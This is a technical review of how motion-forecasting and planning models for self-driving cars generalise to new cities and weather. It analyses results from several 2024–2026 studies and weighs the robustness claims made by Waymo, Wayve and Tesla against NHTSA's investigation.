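A direct claim for geography comes from Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*. The model in this study receives the movements of up to 21 road users over 50 time steps, without a map. One network turns the first 30 steps into a list of numbers, and another predicts the list that would describe the last 20. The "surprise score" is the average squared difference between the predicted list and the list the model computes once it receives those steps. Jaiswal compared four training sets on 24,988 validation scenes from Argoverse 2:

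| Training data | Scenes | Surprise score | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 0.273 | 3 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 63,000 | 0.228 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 0.264 | 1 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 263,000 | 0.236 | 3 |

Training on the mixed set lowers the score by 16.5% compared with training on a nuPlan set of the same size. But Argoverse 2, which is also the test dataset, makes up about 76% of the pool from which Jaiswal drew the mixed set, so roughly 48,000 of the set's 63,000 scenes come from Argoverse 2. The nuPlan set has no scenes from Argoverse 2. Training on data like the test data would be expected to improve a forecaster whether or not the cities were varied.

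Training on 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes scored worse than training on the small mixed set, and this is the comparison that could favour variety over volume. It rests on a single training run that became unstable after about 30 passes through the data, and Jaiswal advises caution about it. The paper also counts each dataset as one geography, although it lists Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas for nuPlan. For Argoverse 2 it names only Miami and Austin, two of the dataset's six cities.

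Another problem is that the score measures surprise in each model's own internal numbers rather than forecasting error in metres, so the scores of two models are not on a common scale. If one model's numbers were all 8.6% smaller than another's, its score would be 16.5% lower even if it predicted no better.

Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of data volume, using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, cut into 59.8 million segments. The training loss fell as a power law of the computing power used, so each tenfold increase cut the loss by about the same percentage. To make the best use of ten times the computing power, the model should grow about fourfold and the data a little under threefold.

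They also found that the best forecasting model for a given amount of computing power is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suggest this is partly because a forecaster needs more examples to learn uncommon driving behaviour. If so, more data helps partly because it brings variety. The effects of volume and variety are hard to separate in this study because the researchers also filtered the recordings for interesting and diverse scenes. Their power law describes how performance grows with computing power and does not predict the size of the loss in a city outside the data.

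The gains from adding training data can also shrink early. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a model trained to imitate recorded drivers approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. That model drives in a simulator and was tested on new scenes rather than new cities. By contrast, AutoBot's average error kept falling as Feng and colleagues increased its training data from 20% to 100% of their 2 million examples.

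The relevance of the training data also matters. In Westny and colleagues' comparison, the most similar training set usually worked far better than the largest. Argoverse 2 would allow a clean test of geographic variety because its scenes have city labels. A researcher could train one forecaster on 5,000 scenes from a single city and another on 1,000 scenes from each of five cities, then test both in the sixth city. Repeating this with more scenes and other held-out cities would show how many additional scenes are needed to match the benefit of an extra city.

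### Building stronger assumptions into the model

A less flexible forecaster may learn fewer patterns from its training data that fail elsewhere. Yao and colleagues' small model, EP, describes movement with polynomials instead of lists of positions. A cubic curve, for example, replaces 50 positions with four numbers per coordinate. The curve can follow a smooth turn but not the jitter that tracking errors add from one position to the next. EP has 345,000 parameters, compared with about 7.6 million for QCNet.

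The EP-Q version had the smallest increase in error when moving in either direction between Argoverse 2 and Waymo. From Waymo to Argoverse 2, its minFDE rose by 49%, compared with 74% for QCNet, mainly because EP-Q had a higher error on Waymo to begin with. Their errors on Argoverse 2 were almost equal, at 1.196 metres for EP-Q and 1.212 for QCNet. The simpler EP-Q therefore matched a model 22 times its size on the new data, although QCNet had trained on reduced input.

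Training on every road user instead of one per scene also lowered EP's minADE on the new data by about 10%. The same change lowered QCNet's error by about 0.05 metres on both the original and the new dataset. Yao and colleagues conclude that it made QCNet less robust, because the increase in error from the original dataset to the new one grew from 88% to 102%. That percentage grew only because QCNet's error was smaller on the original dataset, so the same reduction in metres was proportionally larger there.

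Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, build in two assumptions. One is that a car moves in the direction in which it points:

dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

where v is the speed and θ is the heading. A network predicts how speed and heading change, and solving the equations gives a path without sideways jumps. The model uses six such paths as starting points, and later layers adjust them to the traffic and the map. The final path can therefore still break the equations.

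The other assumption is that only some map information is useful in every city. The model divides its internal description of the map into two halves, then makes one forecast with both halves and another with one half replaced by random numbers. Training penalises any difference between the two forecasts, so the model learns to rely on the half that stays intact.

Zong and colleagues trained the model on Pittsburgh scenes from nuPlan and tested it on nuScenes, which covers Boston and Singapore. Its minADE was 0.897 metres, 13% lower than the 1.036 metres of Wayformer, the next-best model. When they trained on a tenth of Waymo's scenes and tested on nuPlan, the advantage shrank to 3%. A standard forecaster may learn much of what the assumptions provide from more varied training data, but the change in test data could also explain the smaller advantage.

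The 13% is probably a little too high, because Zong and colleagues chose the size of the protected part of the map description that gave the lowest error on nuScenes itself. With 60% protected instead of 50%, minADE was 0.972 metres, only 6% below Wayformer's. A true zero-shot test would fix such settings before using any data from the new city.

With neither component, the model's error rose to 1.484 metres. Either component alone brought it down to about 1.02, so each seems to help. Whether the map component works for the stated reason is less clear. A model trained only in Pittsburgh cannot learn which features differ between cities, so the random numbers may just stop it from relying on too much map detail. Zong and colleagues give no errors for Pittsburgh or for a local forecaster, so their results do not show whether the method closes the gap or lowers the error everywhere.

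### Switching to a simple rule

In a new place, a neural forecaster can do worse than assuming that every car keeps its current speed and direction. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a second network to choose between the two forecasts. This network is trained alongside the neural forecaster, MTR, and learns to give a higher score to whichever forecast came closer to the truth. Its training includes the poor forecasts that MTR makes early on, which serve as examples of failure. The table gives minADE in metres.

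| Forecast | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Choice based on disagreement among three MTR models | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Choice by the learned network | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |

When models trained on Waymo are tested on Argoverse, a learned choice between the MTR and constant-velocity forecasts removes 59% of the gap to a locally trained forecaster, but constant velocity alone removes 56%. From Argoverse to Waymo, the learned choice is 12% better than MTR alone. On familiar data, it is slightly worse than MTR because it sometimes picks the wrong forecast. Disagreement between models is a poor basis for choosing in both directions.

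MTR's errors in this test are also unusually large. Feng and colleagues measured a minADE of 1.50 metres for MTR between Waymo and Argoverse 2, although their set-up was different. When a modern forecaster is clearly less accurate than a straight-line prediction, the cause may be mismatched data formats rather than unfamiliar roads. Better data conversion might then help more than the switch.

When Zong and colleagues retested the method, it ranked last of nine, with a minADE of 3.66 metres on nuScenes and 3.12 metres on nuPlan. On both datasets its brier-minFDE equalled its minFDE, which requires the chosen path to have a probability of 1, so the switch apparently picked the constant-velocity path almost every time. This would be a serious problem for a planner, because a straight path at constant speed cannot represent an oncoming car's left turn.

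### Using a lane map of the new city

Ye and colleagues use lane coordinates, which measure distance along and across the lane, to remove the shape of the road from the forecasting problem. In ordinary coordinates, a car that follows a 90-degree left turn with a radius of 20 metres ends up 20 metres ahead and 20 metres to the left. In lane coordinates, it moves 31.4 metres along the lane and 0 metres across it, as it would on a straight road. The forecaster predicts the path in lane coordinates, and a conversion then maps it back to ordinary coordinates.

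The method works with existing forecasters. The table gives minFDE in metres on road shapes that did and did not occur in training.

| Forecaster | Familiar shapes | Familiar, lane coordinates | New shapes | New, lane coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| WIMP | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| HiVT | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Lookup of similar past tracks | 1.39 | 1.72 | 3.75 | 2.02 |

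For the three neural forecasters, the remaining gap is about 2%. LaneGCN improves the least, probably because it already receives a lot of information about how centre lines relate to one another. Ye and colleagues regard the slightly higher errors on familiar shapes as a trade-off for ignoring details specific to one place.

The method has to choose a centre line before it can convert anything, and it picks the one that best matches the car's recent track in position and shape. Before a junction, however, the lanes for going straight and for turning overlap, so the track may not show which is right. If the method picks the straight lane and the car turns left, the turn appears as a large sideways movement, and its shape again depends on the junction.

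Lane coordinates also cannot correct for differences in driving habits. They make a bend in the new city look like a straight road in the old one, but they contain no information about how early local drivers brake or who goes first. The small remaining gap therefore shows only how well the method handles road geometry within one dataset, and the benefit in a new city could be much smaller.

### Fine-tuning on local recordings

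Park and colleagues compared four ways to obtain a QCNet forecaster for Daejeon and Sejong. They trained for 150 passes through the Korean data, which contain about 494,000 training trajectories. The table gives errors in metres.

| Training | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| American data only | 0.767 | 1.460 |
| Korean data only | 0.540 | 2.720 |
| American, then all of QCNet on Korean data | 0.205 | 0.721 |
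| American, then only the decoder on Korean data | 0.182 | 0.444 |

Training only the decoder gave the headline 66% reduction in error compared with training on Korean data alone. Compared with the imported model, it reduced minADE by 76% and minFDE by 70%. Keeping the encoder fixed may have helped because it leaves fewer parameters that can overfit the local recordings.

The gain may not be as large on streets without recordings. Two vehicles collected all the data on predefined routes, so the test scenes probably show many of the same streets as the training scenes. The data consists of 20,739 scenes of 6 seconds each, or at most 35 hours in total. Park and colleagues did not test how the gain changes with fewer scenes, so an operator cannot tell whether one hour would be enough.

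Fine-tuning can also make a forecaster worse on the data it was first trained on, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. When Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on Waymo and then fine-tuned it on Argoverse 2, its brier-minFDE improved by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but worsened by 0.52 on Waymo. When they trained it on Argoverse 2 and fine-tuned it on Waymo, the score improved by 2.06 on Waymo but worsened by 0.98 on Argoverse 2.

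Joint training avoids forgetting if the operator still has the old data. With 30,000 examples from each of three datasets, AutoBot reached 2.80 on Argoverse 2 and 3.13 on Waymo, better than the forecasters trained on either dataset alone. The operator can also keep a separate forecaster for each city, since the vehicle's location is known. Forgetting could still cause problems within the new city if the local recordings lack a situation that the old data covered, such as a roundabout or heavy rain.

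### Learning while driving

A forecaster can also learn from the traffic around the vehicle, without a prepared local dataset. Six seconds after a 6-second forecast, the vehicle has observed the true path and can train on it. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2024) call this test-time training in *T4P*. Training examples become available only after the forecast period has passed, and only a few at a time.

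Earlier methods mostly updated only the last layer of the network, because changing more of it on so few examples could damage what it had learned. T4P updates the whole network but also trains it to reconstruct hidden parts of the tracks and lanes, which is meant to preserve what it has learned about traffic in general. T4P also stores a short list of numbers for each road user and adjusts it as that road user moves, so it can learn that a particular driver accelerates hard. Road users that have just appeared start with an average for their type.

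The table gives minADE in metres for transfers between datasets. The forecasts cover 3 seconds in the top three rows and 6 seconds in the bottom three.

| Move | Without adaptation | With T4P | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION to nuScenes | 1.047 | 0.537 | −49% |
| INTERACTION to Lyft | 1.391 | 0.391 | −72% |
| nuScenes to Waymo | 0.431 | 0.336 | −22% |
| nuScenes to Lyft | 1.122 | 0.776 | −31% |
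| Waymo to Lyft | 0.621 | 0.549 | −12% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 1.153 | 0.996 | −14% |

T4P helps forecasters trained on the small INTERACTION dataset most and those trained on Waymo least. There is no comparison with a forecaster trained in the new city, so we can't tell how much of the gap T4P closes. T4P might also lower the error in the old city, because learning how a particular driver behaves is useful in any city.

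Adaptation can make forecasts worse. Compared with the unadapted forecaster, the DUA method raised average error by 10% for 3-second forecasts and 18% for 6-second forecasts, and the AML method raised it by 3% and 36%. An operator would need a way to detect such an increase on the road and return to the original model.

Real traffic adds risks that these tests do not measure. After ten minutes in a traffic jam, a forecaster could learn that cars hardly move, and then predict too little movement when the road clears. If the vehicle's sensors keep misplacing distant cars in rain, the forecaster could learn the errors as if they were real movements. A model that changes during a drive also differs from the one the operator tested before release.

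The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a slower cycle alongside such adaptation, in which vehicles detect unfamiliar scenes and the operator adds them to the training data for the next version of the forecaster. This gives the operator time to check the recordings and test the new version in both the old and the new city. Until it is ready, vehicles in the new city have to use the old version.

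## Does driving itself get worse when a trained planner moves to a new city?

Driving usually gets worse when a trained planner moves to a new city, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to a path error several times larger. In one test, a camera-based planner trained in Boston had an average path error of 5.86 metres in Singapore, compared with 0.87 metres for the same planner trained in Singapore. Four studies from 2026 measure the effect of such a move. Each involves a different mix of changes in appearance, road layout and behaviour, and none measures how much of the loss comes from wrong forecasts of other road users.

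### When a forecasting error changes the vehicle's path

A wrong forecast affects driving only if it changes the path the planner chooses. In the example of the oncoming car, suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 1 to waiting and 20 to a conflict with a turning car. Crossing then has an expected penalty of 20p, where p is the forecast probability of a left turn, so the planner crosses only if p is below 5%. If the forecaster predicts 10% in a city where 60% of drivers turn, the planner still correctly waits, despite an error of 50 percentage points. If the forecaster predicts 2% and the true figure is 8%, the planner crosses when it should have waited.

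How much a forecast error affects driving depends partly on where the other car is. A car 100 metres behind the self-driving vehicle can turn into a side street and end up 10 metres from its forecast position without affecting the vehicle's plan. But when two cars 1.9 metres wide drive side by side in lanes 3.5 metres wide, the gap between them is only 1.6 metres. If the neighbouring car merges when it was forecast to stay in its lane, a sideways error of 1.6 metres is enough for a collision, although Argoverse 2 would not count it as a miss.

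The effect of a forecast error also depends on when it occurs, because the planner receives new forecasts as it drives. The planner can correct for an error 60 metres before a junction, but at 20 metres it may be too late, since ordinary braking from 50 km/h takes about 28 metres. A cautious planner may also brake whenever a forecast is doubtful, so bad forecasts cause delays instead of collisions.

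### Why open-loop scores can mislead

An open-loop test compares the planned path with the recorded driver's path, then restarts from the recorded position, so errors don't carry over from one test to the next. A planner that drifts sideways by 0.1 metres per second is 0.3 metres off after a 3-second test, but after 15 seconds of closed-loop driving it is 1.5 metres off and partly in the next lane. As with forecasts, comparing with a single recording also penalises good choices that the recorded driver did not make.

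Closed-loop scores have a different weakness, because they depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. Some simulators replay recorded traffic, which does not react to the vehicle under test. Others use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for following the car ahead. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) replaced IDM traffic in nuPlan with a learned model and found that IDM overstates planners' performance, partly because its cars cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes.

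### Camera-based planners in Boston and Singapore

Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, compared image backbones for planners that turn sensor data directly into a path. The backbone is the network that converts camera images into numbers for the rest of the model. The usual backbone is supervised, meaning that it has learned to name the objects in labelled photos. The others were self-supervised, meaning that they had learned from unlabelled images, for example by predicting hidden parts of them.

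For the open-loop test, they trained a planner called LAW on nuScenes scenes from one city and tested it in both cities. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over 3 seconds, for four of the 19 versions. "Frozen" means the backbone did not change while the planner trained.

| Backbone and its training images | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
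|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, supervised, ImageNet photos | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| I-JEPA, large, ImageNet photos, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 3.61 | 0.73 | 5.60 |
| I-JEPA, small, nuScenes, wide images, frozen | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| I-JEPA, small, nuScenes, square images, frozen | 0.61 | 4.05 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The supervised version's performance drops far more when it moves to Singapore than when it moves to Boston. In Singapore, its error is 6.7 times that of a planner trained there, and its collision rate is 6.19%, compared with 0.58% for the local planner. In Boston, its error is 1.9 times that of the local planner, and its collision rate is 0.62%, compared with 0.32%.

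Driving side is unlikely to explain why planners trained on right-hand traffic do so badly in Singapore, where people drive on the left, although Naeinian and colleagues suggest it does. The supervised planner is already 3.55 metres off after one second, which is like misjudging the vehicle's own speed by 13 km/h. And the large I-JEPA version does worse in the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston.

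The small I-JEPA backbone with wide images gives the best result for Singapore, cutting the Boston-trained planner's error by 84%. But the same design performs poorly when trained in Singapore, even on Singapore scenes. The pattern reverses with square images. None of the 19 versions has an error below 3 metres in both directions. Each result comes from a single training run, and the paper gives two different Boston errors for the wide-image version, 0.79 and 1.38 metres, so unstable training could explain much of the difference between versions.

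The supervised version and the wide-image version learned to drive from the same Boston scenes and faced the same road layout and driver behaviour in Singapore, so the supervised planner's much larger error probably comes mainly from how it processes images. A forecaster that receives a map and tracks does not face this problem directly. The comparison is less strict than a true zero-shot test, because the I-JEPA backbone learned from nuScenes images, apparently including some from Singapore.

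### The same cities in a simulator

For their closed-loop test, Naeinian and colleagues used NAVSIM, a benchmark with scenes from four cities. The original NAVSIM paper calls the simulation "non-reactive", so other road users do not respond to the planner. The score is

score = NC × DAC × [5 × (EP + TTC) + 2 × C] / 12

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping enough time to a possible collision, and C for comfort. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a serious failure can reduce the score to zero, while driving safely but making only 60% of the expected progress still gives 83%.

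The table shows scores in per cent for TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, with a supervised backbone.

| Trained in | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |
| Las Vegas | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |

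The planner trained in Singapore has the lowest score of all in Singapore. The Boston planner drives about as well in Singapore as the local planner, while the Singapore planner scores 38% below the local planner in Boston. Relative to local planners, moving from Singapore to Boston is therefore harder than the reverse, which is the opposite of the nuScenes result.

The amount of training data is a likely reason. The training set has 73 hours from Las Vegas, 12 from Boston, 10 from Pittsburgh and 6 from Singapore. A planner trained on a few hours of local driving can do worse than one trained on many hours from elsewhere, even if the city itself matters. Training on all four cities raises the Singapore score to 59.9, well above any single-city result.

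Self-supervised backbones helped mainly when the planner had no lidar. A backbone called MAE, trained on nuScenes images, raised the Boston planner's average score in the other three cities from 54.0 to 59.2 without lidar, but lowered it from 56.8 to 54.0 with lidar.

### Giving Singapore scenes the appearance of Boston

Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, come closer to isolating the effect of appearance. In their benchmark, CityTransfer, they train models on the Singapore part of nuScenes and test them in Boston on three tasks: detecting objects, segmenting the scene into a map-like image, and planning a path. The planning test is open-loop.

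CityGen then creates extra training images. It projects the lane lines and the 3D boxes around road users from a Singapore scene into each camera view. A vision-language model describes how unlabelled Boston footage looks, and an image generator makes pictures that combine the Singapore layout with Boston's buildings, plants and light. The existing labels still fit because every car and lane stays in place. The models train first on these pictures and then on real Singapore images.

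| Training data | Detection (mAP) | Segmentation (IoU) | Path error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 16.45 | 76.01 | 0.871 | 0.373% |
| Singapore only | 10.18 | 43.47 | 1.045 | 0.442% |
| Singapore and CityGen, Boston style | 13.06 | 50.84 | 0.984 | 0.350% |
| Singapore and CityGen, Singapore style | 11.24 | 46.12 | 1.169 | 0.436% |

Without any Boston training data, detection is 38% worse and segmentation 43% worse than with data from both cities, but the path error rises by only 20%. The path error may rise less because a planner can predict much of a 3-second path from the vehicle's own motion, even when it detects fewer cars. The comparison overstates the effect of the city, because the planner trained on both cities had more than twice as many examples.

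Training on synthetic images in the Boston style reverses 46% of the drop in detection performance and 35% of the increase in path error. The roads, tracks and left-hand traffic in these images are still those of Singapore, so a planner cannot learn from them how people drive in Boston. Path error is 19% higher with images in the Singapore style than with those in the Boston style. This suggests that appearance causes part of the loss, and that a camera-based planner can recover some of it without learning local driving behavior.

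The collision rates are less reliable. With CityGen, the rate is lower than for the planner trained on both cities, and it falls further, to 0.333%, when Qian and colleagues remove half of the real training data. If the test uses the 77 Boston scenes in the nuScenes validation set, which have about 40 samples each, the difference between 0.442% and 0.350% amounts to only about three samples.

### New road layouts and disturbed steering

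In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested planners that receive a map and tracks, as forecasters do, so differences in how the streets looked could not affect them. They converted drone recordings from San Francisco and four German cities into 1,182 scenarios for nuPlan's simulator. The sites include car parks and pedestrian areas, and the scenarios have far more pedestrians and cyclists than the usual nuPlan test. All five planners came from nuPlan and had no further training.

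The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers safety, progress, traffic rules and comfort. In the tests in the table, other road users follow their recorded paths. Progress is a percentage of the human driver's progress.

| Planner | Type | nuPlan test | New sites | San Francisco only | Progress at new sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.84 | 48.07 | 77.77 | 50.21 |
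| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 40.28 | 36.22 |
| PLUTO | Imitation with added rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 59.53 | 39.14 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 36.80 | 48.65 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 72.57 | 86.47 | 83.29 |

PDM-Closed's score falls by 48% even though it did not learn its rules from recordings, so much of the loss must come from harder scenes or from rules that suit ordinary roads better than car parks. Sindelfingen supplies 41% of the scenarios, and PDM-Closed scores only 27 there. Without the Sindelfingen scenarios, its average would be about 63.

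San Francisco gives a clearer comparison because PDM-Closed loses only 16% there. Diffusion Planner loses 59% and PlanTF 52%, so both seem to have learned behavior that does not transfer even to another American city. CaRL, which learned by trial and error in simulation, loses 8%. Canevaro and colleagues point out that CaRL's training rewarded much of what the benchmark scores, which may account for part of its advantage.

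The new sites differed in layout, traffic density and driving customs all at once, and the researchers leave separating these causes to future work. They also relaxed several limits, because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the original ones. For example, a planner can now go 3 metres off the drivable area, instead of 0.3, before it counts as a violation. Planners would probably score even lower at the new sites under the original limits.

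Some of the published examples do show planners misjudging traffic. In an unprotected left turn, several fail to allow for oncoming vehicles. In another scene, all five misjudge a bus's movement and stop in a poor position. The paper does not count such cases, so their share of the total loss is unknown.

The score also depends heavily on how other cars behave in the simulator. When IDM controls them, PLUTO's score at the new sites rises from 36.74 to 63.03, possibly because IDM cars leave it more room than the recorded drivers did. A planner can therefore appear to lose most of its ability in a new place or only about a third, depending on the simulated traffic.

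The benchmark's second part disturbs the vehicle's acceleration and steering to test whether planners can recover from small errors. One kind of disturbance changes at random at every time step. The other tends to persist for about half a second, so the vehicle drifts:

x(next) = x − 2xΔt + σ√Δt × ε

where x is the current disturbance, Δt the time step, σ the strength, and ε a random number from a standard normal distribution. The middle term pulls the disturbance back towards zero.

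On the familiar nuPlan roads, the strongest drift lowers Diffusion Planner's score from 89.87 to 52.90 and CaRL's only from 93.87 to 87.08. An open-loop test would not reveal this weakness because it keeps returning the vehicle to the recorded path. Diffusion Planner loses 41% of its score to drift on nuPlan but 20% at the new sites, perhaps because it was already failing many of the scenarios there without drift. Its scores therefore do not support Canevaro and colleagues' argument that such disturbances and new surroundings compound each other.

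### Practising on a map of the new city

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, adapt a planner to a new city with a map and rough figures for speed and traffic density. Their method, NOMAD, works as follows:

1. Train a planner to imitate recorded drivers in the old city.
2. Place simulated vehicles at random on the lanes of the new city's map, and give each a destination.
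3. Let copies of the planner control all the vehicles. A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
4. Update the planner to earn more points, with a penalty for departing from what it learned in the old city.

The penalty is 0.08 times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new planners' choices. If there were only two possible actions, and the old planner chose them with probabilities of 90% and 10% while the new one chose each with 50%, the divergence would be 0.37 and the penalty 0.03, far less than the 0.75 points for leaving the road. Training can therefore change the planner's behavior where it causes trouble, while the penalty discourages departures from its human-like driving elsewhere.

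The researchers trained planners on 3,200 scenes from one nuPlan city and tested them on 800 scenes from another, each 9 seconds long. A vehicle succeeds if it gets within 2 metres of its destination. The table shows how often vehicles failed, by cause. A failure that involves both a collision and leaving the road counts in both columns.

| Move | Planner | All failures | Left the road | Collided | Ran out of time only |
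|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | Without adaptation | 57.7% | 36.0% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Boston to Singapore | NOMAD | 7.7% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| Singapore to Boston | Without adaptation | 63.3% | 26.9% | 11.2% | 33.3% |
| Singapore to Boston | NOMAD | 13.6% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 9.7% |

NOMAD removes most failures in both directions, but moving city did not cause all of them. A planner trained by imitation on the same number of Singapore scenes still failed in 44.5% of the Singapore tests. The imported planner failed in 58%, so only about 13 percentage points of its failure rate are due to being trained elsewhere. The rest reflects how little either planner had learned from 3,200 scenes.

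Practice in the new city helps more than practice elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of training in Boston, the planner improved in Singapore but remained well behind NOMAD. All the Singapore scenes come from one district, so NOMAD practised on the streets where it was tested. That fits its purpose, since an operator would have the map, but the results do not show how the planner would drive outside the mapped area.

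Road layout seems to be the main difficulty, since 62% of the imported planner's failures in Singapore involved leaving the road. Driving side plays a smaller part. Mirroring the Singapore map, so that traffic keeps to the right, raised the unadapted Boston planner's success rate only marginally. NOMAD helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, where people drive on the same side, as it did between Boston and Singapore.

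The test can show little about how the planner copes with local driving behaviour. The median test scene has only three vehicles, and in the main test the same planner controls all the moving ones, so they all drive the way it does. When the other vehicles instead followed their recorded paths, NOMAD succeeded less often but still did much better than the unadapted planner. But recorded vehicles cannot react to the planner, so this version does not show how it would negotiate with local drivers either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map does not capture local driving culture.

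### What do these driving tests say about forecasting?

The camera-based results are the weakest evidence about forecasting, because much of the drop in performance may arise before the planner predicts what others will do. NOMAD's results are more relevant, since its planner receives the same kind of input as a forecaster. Before adaptation, that planner often left the road, much as the forecasts in Bahari and colleagues' tests did when the road was bent. But leaving the road is an error in the planner's own path, and it could happen even with perfect forecasts of other cars.

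These tests also don't show how many collisions or delays a forecaster's added error causes in a new city. The 65% average increase in forecasting error between nuPlan cities could be harmless if it came mostly from distant cars, or serious if it came from cars that merge and turn across the vehicle's path. None of the four studies reports driving results by weather, so the effect of rain and snow on driving is also unknown.

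A direct test would change only the planner's forecaster. A researcher could run the planner in Pittsburgh with forecasts from a model trained in Boston, then repeat the same scenarios with forecasts from a model trained in Pittsburgh. Any difference in collisions, hard braking or travel time would come from the forecasts. A third run, with the other cars' recorded paths as forecasts, would show how much perfect forecasts could improve driving, as long as those cars keep to their recorded paths.

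## What evidence would support a claim that a driving system is robust to new cities and weather?

To support a claim of robustness, a company would need to report results for each city and each type of weather, and state which local data it used beforehand. None of the companies discussed below appears to publish all of this. Waymo comes closest, with crash rates by city that are far below those of human drivers. But it maps each city and tests there before opening a service, and its tables do not separate rainy miles from dry ones. Wayve, a British developer, has driven one model through hundreds of cities, but its written account of the first 90 gives no failure rate.

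### What the companies claimed

The table compares five claims. The Atlanta claim comes from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) and the snow claim from Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). The first 90 Wayve cities come from Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), and the later total from Business Chief's *What Wayve’s $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders*. The Tesla claim comes from an April 2025 earnings call and is recorded in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

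| Claim | Local preparation | What the company reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety held up in Atlanta | Maps and test drives | Crashes per mile without a human driver | Crash reports go to NHTSA |
| Waymo's system can learn to handle snowy cities | Tens of thousands of miles in snow | Types of test, no failure rate | None described |
| Wayve's model drove in 90 cities without retraining | No earlier data from 14% of cities, sparse data from 47% | Cities visited and hours driven | None described |
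| Wayve's model drove in over 500 cities without retraining | No earlier data from 219 cities | Cities visited | None described |
| A Tesla update stops glare from degrading its cameras | Not applicable | No test results in NHTSA's report | NHTSA investigation in progress |

Wayve's claim is the closest to zero-shot transfer. The company took one model to 90 cities on three continents in 90 days, without HD maps or further training. But only about 13 of those cities (14%) were strictly new to the model, meaning there was no earlier data from them. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, calls the longer tour of more than 500 cities zero-shot because nobody fine-tuned the model for any of them beforehand. At most 44% of those cities meet the strict definition.

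A city missing from the training data can also have familiar traffic. Wayve collects training data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so a new German town may have different streets from Stuttgart but the same traffic laws and similar driving habits.

Wayve reports more than 10,000 hours of driving on the first part of the tour, half of it in dense urban areas and all of it supervised by a person. It does not report how often that person had to take over, which would be the most useful number. An earlier release suggests that local data mattered. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, after training on an additional 500 hours of US data, Wayve's model performed almost as well in the United States as in the UK.

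Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras and requires an attentive driver. NHTSA examined nine crashes in glare, dust and similar conditions, one of them fatal. In these crashes, FSD either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or did not warn the driver until just before impact. FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla's analysis found that an update to the system that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which cars. It also suspected that gaps in Tesla's data had led to under-reporting. The nine crashes don't show that FSD is worse than human drivers in poor visibility, because nobody has published how far it drove in those conditions.

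In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. A claim of robustness to weather needs this kind of breakdown. But NHTSA requested mileage by month, driving mode and vehicle model, which would not be enough to calculate a crash rate in fog. The letter also treats ordinary rain as something wipers can clear, so the investigation may reveal little about rain.

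Tesla also wants approval for FSD in China and Europe, but outsiders have little evidence they can check about how it performs there. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the file on FSD's approval in the Netherlands is sealed.

### How an operational design domain limits a claim

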